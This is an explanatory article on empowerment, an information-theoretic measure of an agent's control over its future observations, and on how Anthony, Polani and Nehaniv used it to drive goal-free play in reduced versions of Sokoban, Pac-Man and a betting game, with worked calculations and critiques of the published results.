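# Empowerment as self-motivation in Sokoban, Pac-Man and other games

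## What empowerment measures and how it differs from counting moves

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure, in bits, of how much an agent's actions can change what the agent will later observe. Tom Anthony, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire in England, used it to make a computer player act sensibly in games with no goal, score or reward.

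A player new to a game may be able to work out what each move would do without knowing what counts as winning. Some moves still look better than others. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but never pull them, jamming a box into a corner is usually a bad idea whatever the goal is. Programmers have mostly dealt with this by writing evaluation rules by hand for each game. In *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification* (2014), Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv wanted to derive a default preference from the game's own rules, which a player could use before it has a goal.

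Alexander Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 in two papers, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* and *Empowerment*. Anthony's first paper with Polani and Nehaniv, *On Preferred States of Agents* (2008), compared empowerment with a measure from graph theory. Their second, *Impoverished Empowerment* (2009), capped the number of action sequences a player may keep. The 2014 paper added a forecast of later control and the game experiments. Anthony's doctoral thesis, *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies* (2017), which Polani and Nehaniv supervised, reprints all three papers with commentary and adds one further game.

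Being prepared has value in itself. In *Empowerment*, a survey of the field, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out that most people would say it is better to own a corkscrew than not, even without having a bottle to open or imagining their lives with and without one. Klyubin and colleagues found the same pattern in chimpanzee status, in money, and in the board game Othello, where players try to keep their "mobility", the number of moves open to them, high, other things being equal. Empowerment is an attempt to measure this value, with the added requirement that the agent be able to observe the difference its actions make.

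### From uncertainty to control

Three quantities from Claude Shannon's information theory go into the definition. Entropy measures uncertainty. If a variable $S$ takes the value $s$ with probability $p(s)$, its entropy is

$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely cells have 2 bits, and a foregone conclusion has none. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

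$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S|A),$$

where $H(S|A)$ is the uncertainty about $S$ that remains once $A$ is known. Its size depends on how often the sender uses each input. Channel capacity removes that dependence: it is the largest mutual information that any distribution over the inputs can achieve.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's step was to treat the world as a communication channel from the agent to itself. The agent "sends" a message by acting and "receives" it by looking at what has happened. For a game, let $A$ be a sequence of $n$ actions from the present state, such as north then west, and let $S$ be the state of the game after them. Then $n$-step empowerment is

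$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S).$$

The maximum is over all probability distributions on the action sequences, and an iterative procedure, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, finds it. The player doesn't have to follow the maximising distribution. $E$ describes what the player could do from here, regardless of what it does, so it is a property of the position, like a chess program's evaluation.

An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same observation has zero empowerment, because $H(S)$ is zero. An agent in a world that changes at random, regardless of what it does, also has zero empowerment, because $H(S)$ is large but $H(S|A)$ is equally large. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes empowerment as a combination of variety and controllability. In the formula, $H(S)$ measures the variety, and subtracting $H(S|A)$ removes the part that the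 agent's actions don't control.

Empowerment also depends on what the agent can observe. Klyubin and colleagues computed the 5-step empowerment of an agent on an infinite grid, where it could step to any of the four neighbouring cells or stand still. On an empty grid, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. An immovable box lowers it slightly nearby, to 5.86 bits, because the box gets in the way. If the agent can push the box, empowerment rises as the agent gets closer, up to 7.79 bits, because the agent can control the box's position as well as its own. If the agent can push the box but can't see it, empowerment returns to 5.93 bits everywhere, because the agent's influence over the box no longer counts.

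### The deterministic case

When every action sequence has one certain result, $H(S|A)$ is zero and mutual information is simply $H(S)$. That is largest when all the reachable states are equally likely, so the formula collapses to

$$E = \log_2(\text{number of distinct states reachable in } n \text{ moves}).$$

The empty grid in the 2014 paper is the simplest example of the calculation. The player must move north, south, east or west at each step and can't stand still. Two moves give $4 \times 4 = 16$ action sequences, but many of them end in the same cell. Four (north-south, south-north, east-west, west-east) return to the start. Eight lead in pairs to the four diagonal neighbours, since north-east and east-north end in the same cell. The other four repeat a move, and each ends two cells from the start in a cell that no other sequence reaches. The player can therefore end in nine different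 cells, so its two-step empowerment is $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits.

Empowerment is a maximum over probability distributions on action sequences, and choosing the sequences uniformly doesn't always reach it. A player choosing among the 16 sequences with equal probability would land back at the start a quarter of the time and on each far cell only one time in sixteen, which gives exactly 3 bits. To get the full 3.17 bits, the player has to favour sequences that lead to the rarer destinations until all nine are equally likely. Adding a "do nothing" action, as in Klyubin's version, raises the two-step count to 13 cells and the value to 3.70 bits.

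In a deterministic game where the player sees everything, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the player can reach. Anthony calls standard empowerment and mobility directly equivalent in such games, which is true if mobility means the number of reachable states. Counting move sequences here would give 16, including seven that lead to states already counted.

### Choosing how far to look

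The horizon $n$ is a free choice, and a poor one can make the measure useless. The 2008 study is the best evidence on this. Anthony and colleagues wanted to know why a measure based on only a few moves ahead agrees so often with human judgements about good positions. They compared it with closeness centrality, the inverse of the total length of the shortest paths from a node to every other node in a network, which is high when the other nodes are near. Computing closeness centrality requires a map of the entire network, whereas $n$-step empowerment requires only the part within $n$ steps.

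Their first network was the box-pushing world, where each node was one arrangement of agent and box and each link was an action. They started with the agent on top of the box and followed every possible sequence of 30 actions, which produced 419,121 nodes. They then computed 3-, 5- and 7-step empowerment for each position of the agent with the box at the centre, and compared the values with centrality. Where the box was out of reach, empowerment was constant but centrality still varied. Once the box came within reach, empowerment and centrality rose together, and this began further from the box when the horizon was longer.

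The second network had 400,000 nodes and a "scale-free" structure, meaning that a few nodes have very many links and most have few, as on the World Wide Web. The horizons tested ranged from 2 to 7 steps. Two steps were enough to tell the well-connected nodes apart. With longer horizons, the agent could reach nearly the whole network from almost any node, so empowerment levelled off near its maximum and the best-placed nodes could no longer be told apart.

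Anthony's thesis calls the two failures "blindness" and "boredom". A blind player has too short a horizon to notice what makes one position better than another. A bored player has such a long horizon that it can get anywhere from anywhere, so it has no reason to prefer any position. Klyubin's 10 × 10 maze illustrates boredom. With a horizon of ten steps, the best cell scores 6.41 bits, equivalent to reaching about 85 of the 100 cells, and the worst scores 4.50. If the horizon were long enough to reach every cell from every other, they would all score $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits. Having the computing power for a longer horizon therefore doesn't solve the problem. The 2008 paper suggests starting with the smallest $n$ and raising it only if the agent can see no differences, which addresses blindness but leaves open when to stop.

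The agreement with centrality proves less than the size of the networks might suggest. Both worlds were deterministic, so empowerment was only a logarithm of the number of nodes within $n$ steps, which we would expect to be related to average distance. Anthony and colleagues expected that a local version of centrality would have done about as well, and described the comparison as a "sanity check". The thesis adds a case where the agreement should fail. In a grid with dozens of boxes, centrality would favour the middle of the group, while short-horizon empowerment would peak equally beside each box.

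### Where control and mobility come apart

Information theory is useful for measuring empowerment mainly in games with chance or hidden information, where empowerment may not be just the logarithm of a count. The 2014 paper includes one small experiment designed to show the difference.

The player starts on top of a wall between two rooms. Moving north or south has no effect, while moving east or west drops the player into the room on that side, and it can't climb back. Anthony and colleagues had two methods each pick one two-move sequence ($n=2$), considering the two moves after it ($m=2$). One was soft-horizon empowerment, the 2014 version of the measure with its added forecast. The other, "greedy mobility", counted the options each sequence would leave open afterwards, chose the sequence with the most and broke ties at random. Each method ran 1,000 times. The researchers then made the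 east room unreliable by rotating its directions in half of all runs, so that north took the player south, south took it east, east took it west and west took it north.

| Sequence chosen | Empowerment, no noise | Greedy mobility, no noise | Empowerment, noisy east room | Greedy mobility, noisy east room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East, east | 51.8% | 7.4% | 0% | 7.4% |
| West, west | 48.2% | 7.7% | 100% | 8.8% |
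| Stay on the wall | 0% | 34.2% | 0% | 35.5% |
| East, then north or south | 0% | 25.0% | 0% | 18.1% |
| West, then north or south | 0% | 25.7% | 0% | 30.2% |

The noise-free columns are less informative because every sequence that greedy mobility chose led to a position with nine options and 3.17 bits of empowerment, so plain two-step empowerment also ranks them equally. The preference for walking well clear of the wall comes from how the soft-horizon method forecasts later control, and Anthony's thesis calls it an artefact of that forecast.

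With noise, the empowerment player went west every time. The paper doesn't explain this numerically, but the one-step case can be worked out by hand for a player in the middle of the noisy room. In any given run, its four moves lead to four different cells, so a count of moves is still four, as in the quiet room. But the player doesn't know which kind of run it is in, so each move has two equally likely results: north leads north or south, south leads south or east, east leads east or west, and west leads west or north. Using the four moves equally often makes all four cells equally likely, so $H(S)$ is 2 bits, the most it can be. Knowing the move still leaves two equally likely cells, so $H(S|A)$ is 1 bit whatever the player does. The capacity is therefore $2 - 1 = 1$ bit, compared with 2 bits in the quiet room.

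With 1 bit of empowerment, the player has four moves but only as much control as two reliable moves would give it. If it uses only north and east, choosing north takes it north or south, and choosing east takes it east or west. These results never overlap, so it can reliably choose between the two pairs of cells. The thesis describes the noise a little differently, as a reversal of directions, but the one-step capacity is also 1 bit under a reversal.

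Greedy mobility doesn't capture this loss, because nothing is missing within any single run. The share of runs in which it entered the east room fell from 32.4% to 25.5%, which is more than chance would normally produce over 1,000 runs. The 2014 paper is therefore slightly too strong in reporting no significant change in its choices. The thesis more accurately describes a slight shift, which is still very different from a complete switch.

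The size of the penalty depends partly on the definition's use of fixed action sequences. Each sequence is chosen in full before the first move, so empowerment as defined here doesn't include the ability to observe and adjust partway through. A player who could adjust would know after one move in the noisy room whether the directions were rotated, since every move has a different result in the two cases, and could then steer perfectly well. The noisy room does offer less control at the moment of planning, but for such a player most of the disadvantage would disappear after the first move.

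## From rating positions to choosing strategies

Empowerment rates a position, but a player has to choose a move. The maximising distribution over action sequences doesn't determine that choice. On the empty two-move grid, for example, it makes all nine destinations equally likely.

A player can still use empowerment to choose a move by computing it for every position one step away and moving to the position with the highest value. Anthony notes that this greedy rule is enough to keep a pole balanced upright on a moving cart. Its weakness is that it gives every state at the horizon the same weight. A position from which the player can reach eight pits with no way out scores 3 bits, the same as one from which the player can reach eight cells of open ground. The greedy rule also returns only one move, while a player with no goal yet might want several different plans.

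### Keeping only a few action sequences

In *Impoverished Empowerment*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv moved from rating states to filtering action sequences. They set a bandwidth limit, which caps how many sequences the player may keep. The player examines every sequence of a few moves (usually fewer than six), computes the capacity, and then discards sequences to meet the limit. A limit of 2 bits leaves four sequences.

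The thinning uses the information bottleneck, a method that sorts inputs into groups while keeping as much information as possible about a chosen output. The inputs here are the action sequences $A$, the output is the later state $S$, and $G$ is the group label. The method looks for the grouping that minimises

$$L = I(G;A) - \beta\, I(G;S).$$

The first term is how much information the label gives about the exact sequence, so a smaller value means heavier compression. The second is how much information the label gives about where the player ends up, and $\beta$ sets the trade-off between the two. The procedure starts from a random grouping, compares each sequence's outcomes with the average outcomes of each group, shifts the sequence towards the closest match, and repeats until nothing changes. The result can depend on the random start, so for the 2014 experiments Anthony and colleagues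 ran the procedure 200 times and kept the best result.

One sequence from each group then survives. In the original 2009 text, this was the sequence that belonged most firmly to its group. The 2014 paper and the thesis's reprint add that it should be the one contributing most to the capacity, where the contribution of a sequence $a$ is

$$I(a;S) = p(a)\sum_s p(s|a)\log_2\frac{p(s|a)}{p(s)}.$$

The papers don't work this out for the two-move grid, but the calculation is short. All nine destinations are equally likely, so each accounts for $\tfrac{1}{9}\log_2 9 \approx 0.35$ bits. North-north is the only route to its cell and contributes all 0.35. North-east shares its cell with east-north, so each contributes 0.18. North-south is one of four ways back to the start and contributes 0.09. (The capacity doesn't fix how routes to the same cell divide its probability, but the Blahut-Arimoto procedure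 divides it equally if it starts from equal probabilities.)

Sequences that end at extreme points are therefore kept, and those that end near the start are dropped first. With three moves there were 64 sequences and 16 end states. A limit of 16 kept one route to each, with no loss of empowerment. A limit of 12 dropped the four end states with the most routes. On an open grid, these are the cells next to the start, which have nine routes each. With six moves and a limit of four, the player kept 4 of 4,096 sequences, and each ended in a cell that no other sequence reached. The remaining sequences very often included one through a doorway, but Anthony counts the preference for extremes as a shortcoming in his thesis, because no remaining sequence represents the more central states.

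A deeper problem with the grouping is that, without noise, the bottleneck has information only about whether two sequences end in the same state, not about how close different end states are. Once there are fewer groups than end states, it merges sequences with different destinations arbitrarily. In a world of four rooms, where the player had four moves and could keep four sequences, nothing in the method favored keeping one that led into each room.

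Anthony and colleagues improved this by adding noise, giving every move a 5% chance of being replaced by a random one. A player diverted by a random move usually lands near its target, so sequences heading the same way now shared some of their outcomes, and the four surviving sequences spread out across the rooms. The paper shows only two example runs with noise and two without, which illustrate the mechanism but don't measure its reliability.

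Unexpectedly, the noisy player also spent moves pushing against door frames. An ordinary move goes wrong 3.75% of the time, because three of the four random replacements are wrong (the thesis has 3.25%, apparently a slip). A push against the frame, which leaves the player in place, goes wrong only 2.5% of the time, because a replacement in the opposite direction hits the other side of the frame and has the same result.

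### Building longer sequences in stages

A short list of sequences also makes it possible to look further ahead. There are $|A|^n$ possible sequences of $n$ moves, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, so each extra move multiplies the work by $|A|$, as *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out. Fifteen moves in four directions give $4^{15}$ sequences, just over a billion.

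Anthony and colleagues instead built 15-move sequences in three stages of five. They examined all 1,024 five-move sequences and kept 16. Twice more, they extended each kept sequence in all 1,024 ways and kept 16 of the results, examining $1{,}024 + 16{,}384 + 16{,}384 = 33{,}792$ sequences in total. The final 16 included sequences that reached the furthest points in the four compass directions. But routes that set off in different directions could still end almost side by side, using up several of the 16 places.

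The 2014 paper uses a milder version, which prunes after every move and keeps one route to each state. In a deterministic game this loses no accuracy, because how the player reached a state doesn't affect what it can do next. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) gives the proof that one sequence per reachable state, with equal probabilities, achieves the full capacity. On an open grid the milder version takes even less computation. The player can reach $(n+1)^2$ cells after $n$ moves, so searching 15 moves ahead means examining 4,960 sequences in total, although the player keeps 256 at the end instead of 16.

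### Adding a second horizon

Noise helped the grouping by making nearby sequences overlap, but it also reduced the player's control. Soft-horizon empowerment gets the overlap another way, by considering what the player could do after the first $n$ moves. It adds a second horizon of $m$ further moves, which the player uses as a rough forecast. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Build sequences one move at a time, keeping one route to each state, until they are $n$ moves long.
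2. Attach every possible $m$-move continuation to each of them.
3. Use a model of the game to find where these longer sequences lead, and compute the capacity, which gives each one a contribution in bits.
4. Average the continuations back onto their first $n$ moves, so that each $n$-move sequence has a spread of possible futures.
5. Group the $n$-move sequences by how much their futures overlap, using the information bottleneck. Each group is a strategy.
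6. From each strategy, choose the sequence whose continuations have the largest total contribution.

The averaged channel in step 4 is

$$p(s_{t+n+m}|a^n) = \frac{1}{|A^m|}\sum_{a^m} p(s_{t+n+m}|a^n,a^m),$$

where $a^n$ is the first part of the sequence, $a^m$ is a continuation, and $|A^m|$ is the number of continuations. This differs from raising the horizon to $n+m$. A longer horizon would treat the entire sequence as the player's choice, while here the player chooses only the first $n$ moves and the rest stays open.

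Anthony and colleagues call the overlap between two such spreads strategic affinity. The smallest example is an empty grid with $n=1$ and $m=1$. A player that goes north can then end two cells north, one cell diagonally north-east or north-west, or back at the start, each with probability one quarter. A player that goes east can end two cells east, one cell diagonally north-east or south-east, or back at the start. North and east share two of their four end cells, so they overlap by half. North and south share only the start, so they overlap by a quarter. Before the averaging, the four moves had no overlap because each led to a different cell.

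If the designer asks for two strategies, the bottleneck groups neighbouring directions. With the four moves equally likely, pairing north with east and south with west keeps 0.5 bits of information about the final cell, while pairing opposite directions keeps only 0.25. Pairing north with west and south with east works equally well, so the random start determines which of these two groupings results. In the two-move grid, the 2014 method produced groups of neighbouring cells, where the 2009 method had merged cells arbitrarily.

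Step 6 is meant to deal with dead ends. If a sequence ends in a pit, all its continuations finish in the same place, so their total contribution is small. Continuations from open ground reach many states and contribute more. When Anthony and colleagues asked for four strategies in a walled gridworld, the chosen sequences all ended well away from the walls.

The 2014 paper also predicts that the new method will remove the bias towards extreme points, but the formula doesn't fully remove it. On the open grid with $n=2$ and $m=2$, all nine destinations leave the player with the same two-step empowerment, 3.17 bits, so a pure forecast of later control would rate them equally. Step 6, worked by hand with one route kept to each destination, instead gives 0.68 bits for north-north, 0.42 for north-east and 0.25 for north-south. The scores differ because each final cell's contribution is still divided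 among all the sequences that reach it, and a player who has gone further out can reach more cells that no other sequence reaches. The score therefore depends on both how much control a sequence leaves the player and how far it takes the player from the other destinations.

This probably explains why the player on the wall always walked well away from it. Assuming large empty rooms on both sides, the same calculation scores east-east and west-west highest, but by less than 1%. That margin is enough because the method always picks the highest score.

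### What the designer still supplies

The player has no goal, but its behavior depends on several choices made by the designer, including the values of $n$ and $m$. Anthony and colleagues suggest that the second horizon may lead to a way of avoiding a fixed $n$, but the published algorithm takes both numbers as inputs. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) adds up empowerment over many horizons, giving longer ones less weight. The designer then has to choose the discount instead of a single horizon.

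The designer also chooses the number of strategies. The 2014 paper leaves open how to do this, and suggests that there is rarely a correct answer. For example, a player might think of "attack" as one plan, or of attacking from the north and from the south as two. A method that finds the number of groups itself could help. The paper suggests that strategic affinity would work with such a method, but doesn't test this.

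The largest input is a model of the game. To compute empowerment, the player has to know the possible results of every sequence of moves from its current position, which Anthony's thesis calls a "God view" of the world. In a one-player puzzle, the rules provide this knowledge. In a game with opponents, the player also needs a model of how they behave, and the 2014 paper proposes treating them as short-sighted empowerment maximisers if no better model is available. The model of the game doesn't have to be perfect, but a player that had to learn it by experiment could make an irreversible move while learning, and the method cannot prevent this.

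Large games pose an additional problem for strategic affinity, because it counts futures as shared only when they contain the same states. Anthony's thesis points out that exact repeats may be too rare in Go, so the designer might first have to divide the board into regions and compare those. That would bring back some of the game-specific knowledge that empowerment was supposed to replace.

### Computing cost

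Pruning keeps the computation for the first $n$ moves small, but the computation for the second horizon grows exponentially with $m$. On an open grid with $n=4$, step 1 leaves 25 sequences. Step 2 turns these into 1,600 sequences with $m=3$ and 26 million with $m=10$. Anthony and colleagues expected that pruning would help here too, but hadn't tried it.

They mention a faster variant that treats the continuations as equally likely throughout and skips the capacity calculation, but forecasts less accurately and produces less consistent strategies. It could be much faster, because equally likely continuations amount to a random walk, and a program can update the probabilities one move at a time without listing the continuations. They didn't test this variant either.

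In *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search*, Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) returned to plain empowerment in deterministic games and estimated it without trying every sequence of moves. Their program builds a tree of positions and records which states it has reached through each one. It chooses which branches to explore using UCT, a rule that balances promising branches against neglected ones. A branch is promising if visits to it have often found new states. When time runs out, the player makes the next move that has led to the most recorded states.

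They tested this in a block world similar to Minecraft, where the player had 12 actions and lava could kill it. An exhaustive search over four steps took 22,621 calls to the game model. Across 1,000 random worlds, the tree search generally chose better moves than random sampling when both were limited to a fraction of those calls, especially with three additions: a bonus for states that no sibling branch had reached, a count of the states visited along the way, and a full expansion of the last step.

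A harder test put the player on a small platform in a sea of lava, with a narrow bridge to a much larger area. There were about 62 billion possible ten-step sequences, and the program could make at most 10,000 calls. With random sampling, the player started towards the bridge in 2% of 100 runs, compared with 52% for the version with all three additions. Tree search alone stayed below 5%, so most of the improvement came from the additions. One of them, counting states along the way, changes the quantity being estimated, because it rewards reaching many different states during the sequence as well as at the end. The program also has no second horizon and doesn't group sequences, so it speeds up rating positions but not choosing strategies.

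Recent work has mostly moved away from listing action sequences. For robots and other systems with continuous movement, *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) approximate the effect of actions on the later state as a linear channel with Gaussian noise. Water-filling, a standard procedure, then finds the channel's capacity by giving the most signal power to the directions in which actions have the most effect. This is fast, but it relies on small changes in action having small, smooth effects. It is a poor fit for Sokoban, where a single push can leave a free box stuck in a corner.

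*Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) is closer to what a game player would need. Its algorithm, SEE, learns a set of skills, each a way of choosing actions in response to the current state, and estimates empowerment from how strongly the choice of skill affects later states. The estimate is a lower bound on empowerment, so a player that has learned poor skills will underrate its position. Skills also let the player adjust partway through, which fixed action sequences don't.

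Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate empowerment from records of what an agent did. They applied their method, EELMA, to language models in text games and in web and tool-use tasks, and found that the estimates correlated strongly with average task performance. But EELMA estimates the influence an agent has through its usual behavior, whereas empowerment as defined in 2005 is the most influence the agent's actions could give it. A low score could therefore mean a bad position or a player that makes poor use of a good one.

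## What the player did in three games

Anthony and colleagues tested soft-horizon empowerment on altered versions of Sokoban and Pac-Man. Anthony's thesis adds a betting game, the Gambler's Problem, which the paper omitted for lack of space.

In ordinary Sokoban, a level has as many marked storage squares as boxes, and the player wins by getting every box onto a square. *AI planning in the imagination* (2023) points out that planning ahead matters because one wrong push can leave the player stuck. Anthony and colleagues kept the pushing rules but removed the storage squares, so the player had nothing to complete. From Pac-Man they removed the pellets, the score and one of the four ghosts, leaving three ghosts to chase the player through the maze. They kept the goal of the Gambler's Problem but wrote it into the rules of the game instead of giving the player a reward.

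Salge and colleagues later described the 2014 work as applying empowerment "to play Sokoban and PacMan", which is true only of these reduced versions. In Sokoban, the program did not play a full game but returned a short list of action sequences from one fixed starting position, and the researchers recorded where each one led.

### A box in a doorway

In the first Sokoban test, a single box blocked the doorway to another room. Anthony and colleagues expected, but didn't test, that most people given four moves before an unknown task would first think of getting the box out of the way. They set $n=4$ and $m=3$ and let the player keep 2 of the 256 possible sequences, partly to see whether it would find both ways to clear the doorway, pushing the box left and pushing it right.

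The player grouped its options differently, treating pushing the box left or right as one strategy and pushing it into the doorway as the other. Over 1,000 runs, these outcomes made up 95.3% of the final states. The rest were nearly the same, except that the player had stepped one cell away from the box.

The two sideways pushes probably fell into the same group because each shares possible futures with the many sequences that leave the box alone. A box pushed into the doorway can't be brought back within three moves, so that push leads to a separate set of futures. It also shuts the player in, at least for the moment, which is an odd choice for a player trying to keep its options open. The push appeared because the program had to return one sequence from each of two groups, even if both sequences in the second group were poor.

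When the researchers raised $m$ to 5, the player stopped clearing the door. In the outcome that now made up 92.7% of the results, it stood directly below the box and left it where it was. From there it could reach 38 states, for an empowerment of $\log_2 38 \approx 5.25$ bits, compared with 31 states and 4.95 bits if it had already pushed the box to one side. Two more moves of forecast were enough for the option of pushing the box either way to outweigh an open door. (The player still kept two sequences with different end states, so the 92.7% must cover a pair of outcomes. The other was presumably still the push into the doorway.)

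Anthony and colleagues regard both results as sensible, and each is easy to defend. But they had predicted that people would clear the door, and with the longer forecast the player left it blocked. If both outcomes count as intuitive, the experiment shows how the method responds to its settings but is a weak test of whether the method matches human intuition.

### Three trapped boxes

In the second, harder Sokoban test, three boxes each sat in a small side room, and each had only one path out that would not jam it for good. A jammed box reduces the player's empowerment because the player can no longer choose where the box goes. Anthony and colleagues set $n=14$ and $m=5$, let the player keep four sequences, and ran the program 100 times.

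They counted a recovery as full if the box got as far as it could in 14 moves, and as partial if it stopped one step short of that. For boxes 1 and 3, full recovery meant bringing the box into the main room. Box 2 couldn't pass through its doorway in 14 moves, so even a full recovery left it short of the main room.

| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recovery | 81% | 43% | 69% |
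| Full or partial recovery | 93% | 53% | 82% |
| Full recovery with four end states picked at random | at most 10% | at most 10% | 2% |

The paper gives no random baseline, so the last row is calculated from its other numbers. There are $4^{14}$ sequences of 14 moves, about 268 million, and only 13 of them fully recover a box: six for box 1, six for box 2 and one for box 3. The 268 million sequences lead to only 229 different states, and the method first keeps one route to each, so the player is choosing 4 end states out of 229. At most six of the 229 have box 1 fully recovered, so four random picks would include one of them at most about 10% of the time.

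The player therefore did far better than chance, though less well than the paper's discussion suggests. Anthony and colleagues write that the algorithm "reliably selects" a set that includes a sequence for retrieving each box, but they report that the player recovered all three boxes in 35% of runs and at least two in 58%. Even counting partial recoveries, it can't have recovered all three in more than 53% of runs, the share in which it recovered box 2 at least partially.

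The weaker claim that every run fully recovered at least one box does hold, though the paper doesn't mention it. The three full-recovery rates add up to an average of 1.93 boxes per run. Runs that recovered all three boxes and runs that recovered exactly two account for $3 \times 0.35 + 2 \times 0.23 = 1.51$ of that. The remaining 0.42 must come from runs that recovered exactly one box, so these make up 42% of runs, which is all the runs that are left.

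Nothing in this level is random, so the differences between runs must come from the method. They probably come from the random start of the information bottleneck, even though each run kept the best of 200 attempts. Anthony and colleagues don't report whether the better-scoring groupings recovered more boxes, so it's unclear whether a more thorough search would have raised the 35%.

The researchers attribute the weaker result for box 2 to the horizon, which was too short for the box to get out. That is plausible, but they didn't rerun the test with a longer horizon. They also chose settings that suited the puzzle. The recoveries took 14 moves, and four sequences were enough to have one per box. In an unfamiliar game, nobody would know either number in advance.

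The researchers credit the grouping into strategies with helping the player find several different goals, but they didn't test the player without it. A simple alternative would be to count how many states the player could reach in five more moves from each of the 229 end states, and keep the four with the highest counts. If those four all involved the same box, that would show that the grouping helps the player find different goals.

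### Pac-Man without the pellets

The Pac-Man player moved first in each time step, and then each ghost took the shortest path towards it, choosing at random between routes of equal length. With this rule alone, the ghosts would follow one another in a line, which is easy to escape. Anthony and colleagues therefore added eight steps to the length of any route that already had another ghost on it, so the ghosts tended to close in from different sides. They chose this penalty, and three ghosts instead of four, partly so that the player would live long enough for different values of $n$ and $m$ to make a difference.

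The player had a model of how the ghosts moved, so it didn't have to discover that they chase or how they do it. For each of its own possible moves, it could draw four samples of where the ghosts might go next. When no ghost had a tie to break, one sample gave the exact answer.

The player had no instruction to avoid the ghosts and the game had no special "death" state, so staying alive mattered only because a caught player could no longer move. It could still see the maze, but every action sequence had the same effect, so its empowerment was zero.

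The researchers tried every combination of $n$ from 1 to 4 and $m$ from 0 to 4. For each combination, they ran 100 games from each of three starting positions, or 6,000 games in all. The player chose one sequence at a time, and its score was the number of time steps it survived.

With no second horizon ($m=0$), the player made no attempt to escape the ghosts, and raising $n$ didn't help, because being caught on the last planned move scored the same as ending that move with open corridors all round. With $m=1$, a sequence that ended in capture scored poorly, like one that ends in a pit, so the player began to run away when ghosts came within its horizon.

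Each further increase in $m$ improved survival, and increasing $n$ generally helped too once $m$ was above zero. The paper also gives the spread of scores for one starting position. From that position, the player needed a combined horizon of three or four moves to survive, and the gains from a larger $m$ levelled off as $n$ grew. The player did better with $n=2$ than the general trend would suggest. After inspecting individual games, Anthony and colleagues attributed this to the maze and one of the starting positions. The advantage was weaker from the other positions.

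They treat $m=0$ as equivalent to standard empowerment, which makes standard empowerment look worse than it is. A player using the greedy rule, which picks the most empowered position one move away, would avoid a captured position because its empowerment is zero. That rule is closer to $n=1$ with a second horizon than to $m=0$. The failure at $m=0$ shows that choosing sequences by their contribution alone is not enough, but it doesn't show that a player needs soft-horizon empowerment to flee.

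Anthony and colleagues also didn't compare the player's scores with those of a random player, a person, or a simple rule such as moving away from the nearest ghost. They describe the result as a strong generic strategy, with average scores no higher than about 50 time steps. A player that used the same model of the ghosts to search for any sequence of moves that kept it alive would presumably also do better by looking further ahead. The experiment shows that survival can emerge without a reward for it, but how well the player survived is harder to judge without these comparisons.

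### Keeping a ghost close behind

The most surprising behavior in Pac-Man was what gamers call kiting, running just ahead of an enemy to draw it along. The player would often move back and forth between two cells until a nearby ghost reached the cell directly behind it, then set off with the ghost following. In the games the researchers watched, the player didn't do this when other ghosts were close enough to surround it. Anthony at first thought this behavior was a programming error and spent some time trying to fix it.

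He and his colleagues explain that a ghost one cell behind the player is completely predictable, because it has only one sensible move. It also can't catch a player that keeps running and has somewhere to go, since the player and ghosts take turns. A distant ghost may have several equally short routes, and its choice can decide whether the player's plans still work.

A following ghost also gives the player more to control. The state of the game includes the ghosts' positions, and a ghost close behind tends to enter the cell the player has just left, so two routes to the same junction can leave the ghost in different places and count as different states. The player can also let the ghost catch it at any time, which adds one more state it can reach. Being able to die at will therefore raises the player's empowerment slightly. If the player could already reach nine equally controllable states,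 a tenth would raise its empowerment from 3.17 to 3.32 bits.

Anthony found it encouraging that a tactic people use in other games had emerged without anyone programming it. The researchers report only what they saw in their games, not how often the player kited or whether it lived longer when it did. The 2014 paper says the tactic wouldn't seem intuitive to a person playing this game and that its value elsewhere is hard to predict. Kiting also relied on the player's model of the ghosts, so it could get the player killed if a real ghost were slightly faster than the modelled one.

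### Betting without a reward

The Gambler's Problem has a known best solution, so it allows a more exact test than the other two games. A gambler has a whole number of units of money and must keep betting until reaching a target or going broke. Each bet can be any whole number of units up to the current balance. A win adds the stake to the balance, and a loss subtracts it. Anthony used a target of 16 units and a 0.4 probability of winning each bet.

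Because each bet is more likely to lose than to win, a long series of small bets tends to ruin the gambler. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that "bold play" is optimal: bet everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* gives their result for whole-unit stakes like these. Three balances show how it works:

- With 8 units, the gambler bets all 8 and reaches 16 with probability 0.4.
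- With 4 units, the gambler bets all 4 to reach 8, and then has to win again. The chance of success is $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$.
- With 12 units, the gambler bets only 4. A win reaches 16, and a loss leaves 8 units for a second attempt, so the chance is $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.64$. (The thesis gives the balance after a loss as 12, a misprint for 8.)

Empowerment alone gives the player no reason to stop at 16, so Anthony added a state he calls "paradise". A player that reaches 16 units enters paradise, and from then on every bet wins. The player gets no reward for arriving, but it gains more control over its future. A bankrupt player can't bet, so it has no control.

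Anthony says paradise is attractive because winning is certain there and more bets are possible. Over a single bet, only the number of possible bets matters. A player in paradise with 16 units can choose among 16 stakes, each leading to a different balance, so it has 4 bits of empowerment. An ordinary player with 8 units can choose among 8 stakes and has 3 bits, even though it can't predict whether it will win. Its stake can always be worked out from the new balance, since 11 and 5 both mean that it bet 3. Over several bets, different choices can lead to the same balance, and then certainty helps too.

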